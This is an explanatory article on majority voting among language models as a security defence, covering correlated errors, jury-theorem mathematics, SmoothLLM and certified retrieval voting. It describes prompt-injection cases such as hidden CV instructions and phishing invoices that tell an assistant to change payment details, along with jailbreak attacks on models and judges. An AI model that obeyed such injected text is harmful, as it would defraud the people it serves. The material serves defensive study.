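# Majority voting among language models as a defence, and the errors the voters share

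## What does it mean to use a vote among language models as a defence?

Majority voting, as a defence for systems built on language models, means putting the same question to several models and acting on the most common answer. The idea comes from juries and safety engineering, where a fault in one member should do no harm if the other members do not share it. With more than two possible answers, the winner may have less than half the votes, so the rule strictly requires only a plurality.

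Suppose a company uses an assistant program to handle its email, and an invoice arrives with a request to pay a supplier at a new bank account. Before acting, the assistant sends the message to five language models and asks each whether it is safe to act on. Three answer yes, two answer no, and the assistant changes the account details. The same three-to-two result could mean that the two dissenters misread an honest message and the vote avoided a needless delay, or that the same trick fooled all three models that answered yes and the vote let a fraud through.

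### Agents, errors and hidden instructions

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. An agent is a language model with its own task and its own context, which is all the text the model works from at a given moment. Many agents also have tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system.

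Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list several ways agents err. Their abilities are uneven in ways a person's are not, so an agent that can do hard market analysis may misread a simple bar chart. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the answer. Performance can degrade as an exchange grows longer. And because the software picks each token partly at random, the same request can produce different answers on different runs. A vote is well suited to catching this last kind of error, because it comes and goes between attempts. But Reid and colleagues treat gaps in ability, such as a weakness at reading charts, as consistent, so asking the same model again will tend to produce the same mistake.

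Other errors come from outside the models, as in prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text in the input works on the model as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one stretch of text, so a candidate who adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the CV may get an interview. A database can be built to keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such boundary because it uses everything it receives to predict the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

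The invoice example resembles a real case. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on research by the security company Barracuda into emails that carry one lure for the human reader and another for the reader's AI assistant. One invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the summarising model to add a fake priority task that changed a vendor's payment details. Attackers commonly hid such instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters.

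Recent models resist most such attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% for its GPT-5.6 Sol model against attacks delivered directly in the chat, and an average of 3.77% when the attack was in content that an agent was processing. Although a few per cent is low for a single email, it is high for a mailbox that anybody can write to. This is why having more than one model read each email is appealing.

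### Four kinds of panel

A panel is any set of models, agents or repeated samples whose answers a rule combines into one decision. The errors a panel can correct depend on how its members differ.

The simplest panel consists of repeated samples from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning and answer many times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. They ignored the reasoning and kept the most common answer, which is the *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer in sample *i* and the term is 1 if the two match and 0 if not. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted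 for length, gave almost the same result, 74.1%. Those probabilities hardly differed between samples and did not separate good solutions from bad ones, though agreement between samples partly did.

The voters in self-consistency are samples from the same model that differ only by chance, so the vote can cancel only errors that arise by chance. The experiments in *SecInfer* (2025) showed that injected text may steer most of the samples, in which case self-consistency returns the attacker's answer.

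A designer can also keep one model and change the input. The system rewords the email for each voter, deletes different passages from it, or cuts it into pieces and asks about each piece. This helps against errors that depend on exact wording. It also helps against hostile text that sits in one place, because a hidden line in the footer reaches only the voters whose copy includes the footer. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake under every wording. When the email is cut up, a piece may not contain enough for anyone to judge it, and attackers can exploit that. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, describes attacks that spread a harmful request over several pieces, each less suspicious on its own.

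In a panel of different models, the voters differ in their weights, their training data and their developers' choices. Such a panel could cancel a fault peculiar to one model, including a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in training. But a panel can be less varied than it looks. Five agents with different job titles may all run on one model, which makes them closer to five samples of that model than to five different models for the purpose of cancelling errors. Yang and colleagues name shared models, prompts and sources of evidence as causes of correlated behaviour.

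In the remaining kind of panel, models vote on what another model has produced. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three small models from three developers grade answers to questions, and compared the grades with those of human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the Natural Questions data set, the panel scored 0.763, while the much larger GPT-4, judging alone, scored 0.627. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4.

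This design targets favouritism. In one test by Verga and colleagues, the judge that overrated a model most was that model itself, and pooling judges from separate families dilutes this effect. The panel did not always outperform a single judge. On the HotpotQA questions, one of its members, Anthropic's Haiku, agreed with the humans slightly better alone (0.873 against 0.867). On Natural Questions, an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's agreement with the humans from 0.627 to 0.725, so its weaker performance was partly due to its prompt.

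Language models that grade outputs can also serve as a defence by inspecting an output or a proposed action before the system lets it through. But these judge models also read the hostile text, so they can be attacked as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack that searches for effective wording succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts on judge models. It also proposes comparing verdicts across a committee of models to catch attacks that contain no obvious command for a filter to detect.

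The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the choice of judges. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees that accept database code only when every judge agrees. Under that rule, a single judge can block an output, rightly or wrongly, whereas under majority rule one judge's objection is not enough.

### Three threats to the vote

Random errors occur separately in each model, so one of the five might misread an invoice today and a different one might make a mistake tomorrow. If each model errs on one message in ten, independently of the others, a majority of the five errs on fewer than one in a hundred. This is an instance of the theorem Condorcet published in 1785.

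The form of the question also matters. Wang and colleagues expected self-consistency to work because correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to many different answers. A question about whether an email is safe lacks that advantage because it has only one wrong answer. Every mistaken voter gives that answer, so the right one needs an outright majority. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, PaLM-540B gained 6.3 points from voting, compared with 17.9 on the school mathematics. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

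A corrupted member is a voter that an attacker, a poisoned input or a hidden instruction steers towards a chosen answer. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for auditing the messages between agents, distinguishes corruption from ordinary error in its threat model. The attacker controls some of the auditors and coordinates their votes, while the honest auditors also make mistakes. If two of five members are corrupted, the other three must all be correct, because one mistake among them lets the attacker decide the vote.

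The same proposal assumes that the attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors. That is reasonable when the attacker has to break into machines one by one, but harder to justify when the whole panel reads the same document. The attacker writes the hidden text once, it reaches all five models, and every model that follows it is corrupted.

A shared bias is a tendency towards the same wrong or one-sided answer that most voters have before the vote. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined fraud-detection system with five agents, each built by further training the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of language that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree, even though nobody has tampered with any of them. Adding a sixth agent built from the same base model would raise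 the reported confidence without catching the fraud.

Agents can also converge because they see one another's votes and change their own to match. Reid and colleagues treat this separately, as conformity bias. Secret ballots remove that pressure but don't correct a leaning the voters already had.

### What makes some models dominant

How many voters share a bias depends largely on where the voters come from. A model family is a group of models with a common developer, base model or ancestor. Dominant models belong to the few families that supply most of the voters on panels, or whose outputs other developers use as training material.

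One cause is that few developers have models that people consider good enough for the job. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of 300 patient records, used a jury of three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more than 10,000 gradings. The panel used by Verga and colleagues also included one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its third came from their own company, Cohere. The jurors in the patient-record study agreed so closely that taking the median of their scores offered no clear advantage over the mean. The jury's agreement with human experts was generally good, but it was consistently stricter than they were, and averaging across three developers' models did not remove that difference. The researchers found the difference because they had 300 expert scores for comparison, which they then used to calibrate the jury.

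Models also share errors because they train on some of the same data. Reid and colleagues point to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A misconception that is widespread on the web can therefore enter models whose makers have never worked together. Reid and colleagues add that most models share a basic architecture and similar methods of training on human feedback.

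Developers also build multiple agents on the same base model. Using different base models costs more and is less convenient than maintaining one system. In 2025, Reid and colleagues described agents that share a base model as the status quo.

The fourth route is training on another model's outputs, often called distillation. A developer has a strong model write answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The second model can pick up the first one's mistakes along with its skills, so a panel that includes both may have less variety than you would expect from two companies' models.

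### How voting became a defence

Engineers relied on voting long before language models existed. A classic design for critical control systems runs three copies of a computer and passes on whatever output at least two of them produce. This protects against a broken part but not against a design flaw present in all three. Ensembles in machine learning use the same idea, combining the predictions of several models. In a random forest, for instance, many decision trees vote, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

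Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 and called it a "self-ensemble" because it draws many votes from one model without training any others. Verga and colleagues introduced their juries in April 2024. Both methods were meant to produce better answers or fairer grades, not to defend against an attacker.

Surveys of agent security from 2025 onwards list voting as a defence in its own right. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) describes a class called "Consensus Defense", which covers voting, debate and reasoning from evidence. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (May 2025) describes "Cross Verification", in which several agents carry out the same task independently and check one another's outputs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (October 2025) adds the practical objection that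 consensus among agents drastically multiplies the number of tokens used, and so the bill. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), consensus means that several agents must agree before the system takes certain steps.

Researchers disagree about whether the defence belongs on these lists. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that votes can correct individual errors, as ensembles do. The MAS-Shield proposal by Wang and colleagues uses committees because a lone auditor is a single point of failure, vulnerable to targeted attacks and its own hallucinations. But Yang and colleagues warn that when voters share a model, context or source, their agreement can make the evidence look stronger than it is, and five votes may then carry little more information than one.

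## When does a majority beat its members, and what does correlation do to it?

How much a vote among five models helps depends on how accurate the models are and how often they fail together. The simplest case is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, says rests on four assumptions: a simple majority chooses between two answers, each voter is right with a probability *p* above one half, *p* is the same for everyone, and the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, an odd-sized panel is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

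Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or all five of them are. Three right voters can occur in 10 combinations, four in 5 and five in 1, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. Three such voters would reach 78.4% and eleven would reach 92.2%. A large enough group can be very accurate even when each voter is barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a wrong majority about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions.

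Adding two voters to a panel of three changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both new voters side with the minority. If each voter is 70% accurate, the new voters correct a wrong result on 9.3% of questions and overturn a right one on 4.0%, for a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. In general, the ratio of corrected to overturned results is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is each voter's accuracy, so extra voters help only if *p* is above one half.

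The same arithmetic makes a majority less accurate than its members when *p* is below one half. If five voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 31.7% of the time, and if each is right 30% of the time, the figure falls to 16.3%. Shapley and Grofman show in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that as a group gets very large, its accuracy goes to 1 if *p* is above one half and to 0 if *p* is below it, and stays at one half if *p* is exactly one half. You can't tell from the vote count which case applies. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that a 60–40 split in a large electorate is equally consistent with voters who are right 60% of the time and voters who are right 40% of the time.

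Real panels mix strong and weak voters. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that as a panel of independent voters of unequal ability grows, the majority's success depends on whether their average accuracy is above one half. But a small mixed panel can still do worse than its best member. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Panels with the same average accuracy can also perform differently. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, compare two panels that average 70%, one with three voters at 70% and the other with two perfect voters and one at 10%. The second panel is never wrong, because its two perfect members always outvote the third. Arrhenius and Markström attribute this to the perfect members and warn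 against crediting diversity.

Anyone relying on a majority vote also has to show that the voters are competent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails for an arbitrarily chosen sequence of independent voters, unless the system gives more weight to voters who are more likely to be right.

### How many votes are correlated votes worth?

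Independence is the hardest assumption to meet, because voters can err together without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. The advisers aren't allowed to talk to each other, but they all read the same published figures and rely on the same theories about markets. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong at once. Even weather that gives everyone a headache would correlate their mistakes. Language models share training data and prompts, which correlate their errors in the same way, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

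Let Xᵢ be 1 if voter *i* is right and 0 if not. The variance of each Xᵢ, a measure of how widely it scatters around its mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, so their covariance is *r* *p*(1 − *p*). Two voters who are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong on 9% of questions when *r* is 0, and on 15.3% when *r* is 0.3.

The average of the *N* votes is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by *N*. Its variance contains *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, all divided by *N*²:

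[*N* *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) *r* *p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

For independent voters this reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the actual panel's. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand voters are worth fewer than two independent ones.

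| Correlation *r* | 5 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters | Ceiling, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 101 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, applies it to three language models that give advice on buying and selling shares. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, so their three votes count as only 1.03 independent votes.

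### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but majority accuracy depends on how often that average falls below one half. Two panels with the same variance can differ greatly in how often that happens.

Kaniovski considers three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Their majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 84.4% if they were independent. So the correlated panel may do worse than a single voter, or better than an independent panel.

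In the worst case, all three voters are right on 55% of questions, exactly one is wrong on 15%, and exactly two are wrong on 30%. In the best case, all three are right on 45%, exactly one is wrong on 45%, and all three are wrong on 10%. Both cases average 0.75 wrong votes per question. Two wrong votes are enough to decide the outcome in a panel of three, and a third doesn't change it, so errors do the most damage when they come in pairs.

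To get a single figure, you have to assume something about how all three voters behave together. Zhang assumes that each question has its own level of difficulty, which sets a common accuracy for the voters, and that this accuracy follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Majority accuracy for three voters is then

*p*(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))(3 − 2*p* + *r*(2*p* − 1)) / (1 + *r*).

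For *p* above one half, the majority accuracy given by the formula falls steadily from the independent value at *r* = 0 to the accuracy of one voter at *r* = 1. In Kaniovski's example, the formula gives 80%. Kaniovski's methods for filling in the missing information give 78.8%, 80.4% and 84.4%, the last of which equals the figure for independent voters. Zhang didn't test the beta assumption and uses the formula only to show the direction of the effect.

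Correlation also makes both right and wrong unanimous verdicts more common. In the version of Kaniovski's example that gives 78.8%, all three voters are right on 50.6% of questions, up from 42.2% under independence. They are all wrong on 4.4%, up from 1.6%. A rule that requires unanimity therefore accepts more right verdicts, but also nearly three times as many wrong ones.

### Trap questions: a constructed example

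A common cause of error can improve a panel's overall accuracy while making its worst failures worse. Suppose one question in five is a trap that each voter answers correctly only 20% of the time, and each voter answers the other questions correctly 82.5% of the time. The voters err independently within each type of question. Average accuracy is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.70, the same as in the Condorcet example.

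The majority of five is right on 95.9% of ordinary questions but only 5.8% of traps, compared with 20% of traps for a single voter. Overall it is right about 77.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for independent voters. As more voters join, the panel gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the traps wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. Going from one voter to five raises the overall score by almost eight points, so someone who checked only that score would miss the drop in accuracy on traps.

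The correlation comes from the variance in accuracy between questions, which is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7)² + 0.8 × (0.825 − 0.7)² = 0.0625. Since the voters err independently within each type of question, this variance is also the covariance between any two of them. Dividing it by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a correlation of about 0.30, so the five voters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

The next table compares this panel with three other constructed panels. In all four, a single voter is right 70% of the time.

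| Accuracy of each voter | Correlation | Effective votes of five | Majority of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 5 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 20% on one question in five, 82.5% on the rest | 0.30 | 2.3 | 77.9% | 80% |
| 52% on five questions in eight, 100% on the rest | 0.26 | 2.5 | 71.1% | 100% |
| 40% on half the questions, 100% on the rest | 0.43 | 1.8 | 65.9% | 50% |

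The second and third panels have similar correlations and similar effective numbers, but the second levels off at 80% accuracy while the third eventually reaches 100%. Voters in the third panel are always slightly better than a coin toss, so enough of them will get every question right, though it takes thousands. In the fourth panel, adding voters lowers accuracy from the start, even though each voter is right 70% of the time overall. A large panel's accuracy depends on the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely right than wrong. Neither average accuracy nor the correlation determines that share.

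Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, prove a general theorem of this kind. In their model, the truth affects the jurors only through one shared body of evidence. Each juror reaches the ideal reading of that evidence, the one a perfect interpreter would give, more than half the time. But the ideal reading can be wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal reading approaches 1, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the trap example, that probability is 80%. The same limit applies to the five models that read the invoice in the opening example. If the email is a good enough forgery, adding more models will only make the majority more likely to judge it genuine, whereas a phone call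 to the supplier would add new evidence.

Condorcet's theorem usually still doesn't apply when you treat each kind of question separately, even though the trap voters are independent within each kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why. To make the voters independent, you have to hold fixed everything that influences them all, including any misleading evidence. But then, in some cases, the voters will be wrong more often than right, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence.

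The encyclopedia entry gives a weaker assumption, which is that for any amount *x*, the voters have an accuracy of one half plus *x* at least as often as one half minus *x*. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy may level off below 100%. The fourth panel in the table breaks this condition, because its voters have an accuracy of 40% on half the questions and exactly 60% on none. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from their own version of the theorem that large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

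### What theorems still guarantee

In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a guarantee for correlated voters that needs only their average accuracy and the covariances between pairs. As Arrhenius and Markström state it, the probability of a correct majority is at least

*d*² / (σ² + *d*²).

Here *d* is how far the expected number of right votes exceeds half the panel, and σ² is the variance of the number of right votes. For voters of equal accuracy and equal correlation, dividing through by *N*² turns this into

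(*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/effective votes].

The effective number gives only a minimum for majority accuracy, and often a very low one. For five independent voters, each with 70% accuracy, it guarantees 48.8%, but the true figure is 83.7%. For the trap panel, it guarantees 30%, but the true figure is 77.9%. The bound is loose because it must cover every way larger groups of voters could err together.

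The guarantee becomes useful when it exceeds the accuracy of one voter, which requires more than *p*²/(*p* − ½)² effective votes. Voters who are right 70% of the time need more than 12.25, which is possible only if their correlation is below about 0.08. Voters who are right 90% of the time need just over 5, so their correlation can be almost 0.20. A panel below the threshold may still beat its members, as the trap panel does with 2.3 effective votes, but accuracy and correlation alone can't guarantee it.

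A model with an opinion leader shows that this condition can't be relaxed. Suppose each voter copies a leader with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone, and that the leader and the voters judging alone are each right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − *c*)*p*. A very large panel overrules the leader only if this probability is above one half, which at 70% accuracy means that *c* must be below 28.6%. In this model the correlation between two voters is *c*², and 0.286² is about 0.08, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, a very large panel repeats the leader's verdict and is no more accurate than one voter. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) develops translations of this kind, from a leader's influence into covariance and correlation, so that results from one kind of model can be applied to another.

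Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large group will still find the right answer if the average covariance between its members shrinks towards zero as the group grows and some milder conditions hold. This can happen in a social network where people mainly influence their neighbours, because two people picked at random from a large network are then barely correlated. The covariance is less likely to shrink in a panel that grows by adding models from the same few families, since each new member is about as correlated with the others as the old ones were.

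Influence between voters can stop a group from becoming reliable. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) describes an urn model, published by Berg in 1993, in which votes depend on one another. If the positive correlation is strong, the probability that the majority is right never approaches 1, however many people vote. The paper then simulates voters who start out uninformed and repeatedly copy or oppose the people they meet, including committed leaders who never change their minds. Networks built around a few highly connected hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks that mostly connected neighbours. Social influence could also leave the majority less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the committed leaders.

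Adding voters can also lower a panel's accuracy up to a certain size, after which further voters help. Kaniovski proves this for equally accurate voters whose dependence consists entirely of positive correlations between pairs. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a generalized jury* (2009) gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for large panels to become reliable under arbitrary dependence. It settles the question completely for exchangeable voters, meaning voters who could swap places without changing the probabilities.

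### When negative correlation helps

Voters are negatively correlated when one tends to be right where another is wrong. For a panel that is right more often than not, negative correlation is better than independence. Suppose five models each fail on two subjects out of five, and a designer picks them so that exactly three are right on each subject. Each model is right 60% of the time, but the majority is always right. The majority of five independent voters with the same accuracy would be right only 68.3% of the time. The correlation in this panel is −0.25, which makes the variance of the average vote zero.

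The same arrangement makes the majority less accurate if the voters are right less than half the time. If exactly two of the five are right on every subject, each voter is right 40% of the time on average and the majority is always wrong, whereas the majority of five independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 31.7% of the time. Negative correlation keeps the number of correct votes close to its average, so it helps only when that average is more than half the votes.

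There is also a limit to how negatively correlated a panel's votes can be. If all pairs have the same correlation, that correlation can't go below −1/(*N* − 1), because the variance of the average can't be negative. The limit is −0.5 for three voters and −0.01 for 101. Kaniovski explains the reason with three jurors and two possible answers. If the second juror always disagrees with the first, and the third always disagrees with the second, the third must agree with the first.

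### When there are more than two answers

With many possible answers, the most common one can be right even if most voters are wrong. Suppose each of five independent voters is right 40% of the time. If every mistaken voter gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 31.7% of the time. If each mistaken voter is equally likely to give any of six wrong answers, the right answer wins 59.6% of the time, with ties broken at random. As the panel grows, the first figure approaches 0% and the second approaches 100%.

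In a large panel of independent voters, the right answer only has to be more popular than the most popular wrong answer, not more popular than all the wrong answers combined. Self-consistency depends on this. If the voters all learned the same false fact, their errors fall on the same answer, and the right answer may lose with as many votes as it would have needed to win had the errors been spread out.

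The correlation *r* doesn't show whether voters who are wrong choose the same wrong answer, because it is calculated only from whether each voter was right or wrong. Two panels can fail on the same questions and have the same *r* even if one spreads its wrong votes over several answers and the other puts them all on one. Telling them apart requires recording which wrong answer each voter gave.

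## What does a vote guarantee when some voters or inputs are corrupted?

Condorcet's formula gives probabilities because honest voters make mistakes by chance. An attacker who controls some of the voters can have them all give the same wrong answer on the question that matters, such as whether to pay an invoice. Defences against this aim to guarantee that the result stays the same whatever a limited number of corrupted voters or inputs contribute.

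### Many altered copies of one prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce material its developer trained it to refuse. One attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of odd-looking characters that has this effect when added to a request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that these strings are fragile, and that randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

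Their defence makes *N* copies of the incoming prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and sends every copy to the same model. An automatic judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a response picked at random from the majority side. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*.

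This is Condorcet's formula with α in place of *p*, except that ties count in the defender's favour. For any given prompt, the votes are independent because the defender draws the changes to each copy separately. Independence isn't guaranteed when the voters are a panel of different models.

The defender has no such control over α. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4% chance of blocking the attack, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15.0%, half the 30% chance with a single altered copy. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the added string change. α is then the probability that the random changes alter at least *k* of those characters.

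The defence worked well against GCG, the attack it was built for. Without it, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models of the period. With more than six copies, the defence cut that to less than 1% for both. Attacks that Robey and colleagues optimised against a stand-in for their own defence were no stronger. But the defence cut the success rate of another attack, PAIR, by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR writes persuasive requests in ordinary language, which still make sense with a few typing errors in them.

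Changing characters at random also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) addresses this loss by using transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning instead of random character changes.

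Real attacks also don't fail at a sharp threshold of *k* characters, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the threshold with a probabilistic assumption fitted to measured success rates. Its guarantee is closer to what happens in practice, but it holds only for the kinds of attack measured, and the tests covered only models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Many sources for one question

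Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search the web or a document store and give the model the passages they find along with the question. If the system joins ten passages into one text, a single malicious passage can control the answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that sorts retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) had applied the same principle to training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes that method as training classifiers on parts of the data that don't overlap and taking their majority vote, so a poisoned example affects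 only one voter.

The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the winning answer leads the runner-up by *L* votes. A corrupted group that switches from the winner to the runner-up takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, which cuts the lead by 2. If it switches to some third answer, the lead falls by only 1, as *Run-Off Election* (2023) sets out in its proof. So *c* corrupted groups can cut the lead by at most 2*c*, and the winner is safe as long as

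*L* > 2*c*.

If ten groups split 7–2–1, the winning answer leads by 5. Each corrupted group can reduce that lead by at most 2, so with two corrupted groups the original winner still wins, 5–4–1 at worst. Three corrupted groups can give the attacker a 4–5–1 win, but only if all three come from the winner's seven. If the three had already voted for other answers, the worst result is 7–3 and the winner doesn't change.

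Xiang and colleagues count differently, because an attacker who plants new pages pushes the lowest-ranked honest passages out of the top ten. They count only the votes from the passages that remain and require a lead greater than *c*. If three planted passages displace three votes for the winner, the remaining tally is 4–2–1, and a lead of 2 is too small for a guarantee. If they displace the three votes for other answers, the tally is 7–0–0 and the winner is guaranteed. The two conditions agree in the worst case, but knowing which passages would drop out can extend the guarantee to more questions.

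The counting argument also works in reverse, from the tally after any attack, which is the only one available to a system in use. If that tally is 7–2–1 and at most two groups are corrupt, the leading answer must already have led by at least one vote before the attack.

On 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with ten passages each from Google Search, voting with Mistral-7B was right 81% of the time without an attack. For 71% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay right whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 78% and 69%. The ordinary system, which joins the passages, scored 79% with Llama-2-7B without an attack, only one point more than voting, and had no guarantee.

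A plain vote works badly when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per group, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another adds up the probabilities that the groups give to each possible next token, which limits a corrupted group's influence on each token because a probability can't exceed 1. With Llama-2-7B on short-answer questions, a prompt injection produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time in the ordinary system and 12% with the keyword method. The guarantees covered 34% of questions, a smaller share than for multiple choice.

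Larger groups of passages give the model more context for each answer but leave fewer votes. Putting every passage in one group is the same as using the ordinary system. The method suits questions that a single passage can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require combining several passages to future work. The guarantee covers no questions when five of ten passages are malicious.

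Later work keeps the separation but changes the next step. *PRA-RAG* (2026) argues that RobustRAG needs too much computation and that its outputs are hard to combine, and proposes its own provable method. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also offers a certifiable form of consensus. *ShieldRAG* (2026) has the model answer from each document separately, then uses each candidate answer to rewrite the question and search again. It bases the final answer on the evidence from that second search, so the candidates serve more as leads than as votes.

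None of this helps with the invoice email from the opening example if the email contains all the evidence, because every voter then reads the hidden instruction.

### Agreement without a trusted counter

In RobustRAG, one program collects and counts the votes. Agreement is harder when agents share no trusted counter and must message each other, because a corrupted agent can tell one agent "safe" and another "unsafe". Engineers call an agent that can misbehave in any way "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability to reach agreement despite such agents.

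If one of three agents is corrupted, the two honest ones can't be sure of reaching the same verdict. Suppose agent A judges an email and reports to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. A tells B "safe", but C says that A told it "unsafe". Either A lied to one of them or C is misreporting an honest A, and B can't tell which. B has to accept "safe" in case A is honest. But if A did lie, C heard "unsafe" from A and "safe" from B, so by the same reasoning C has to accept "unsafe", and the two honest agents end up with opposite verdicts.

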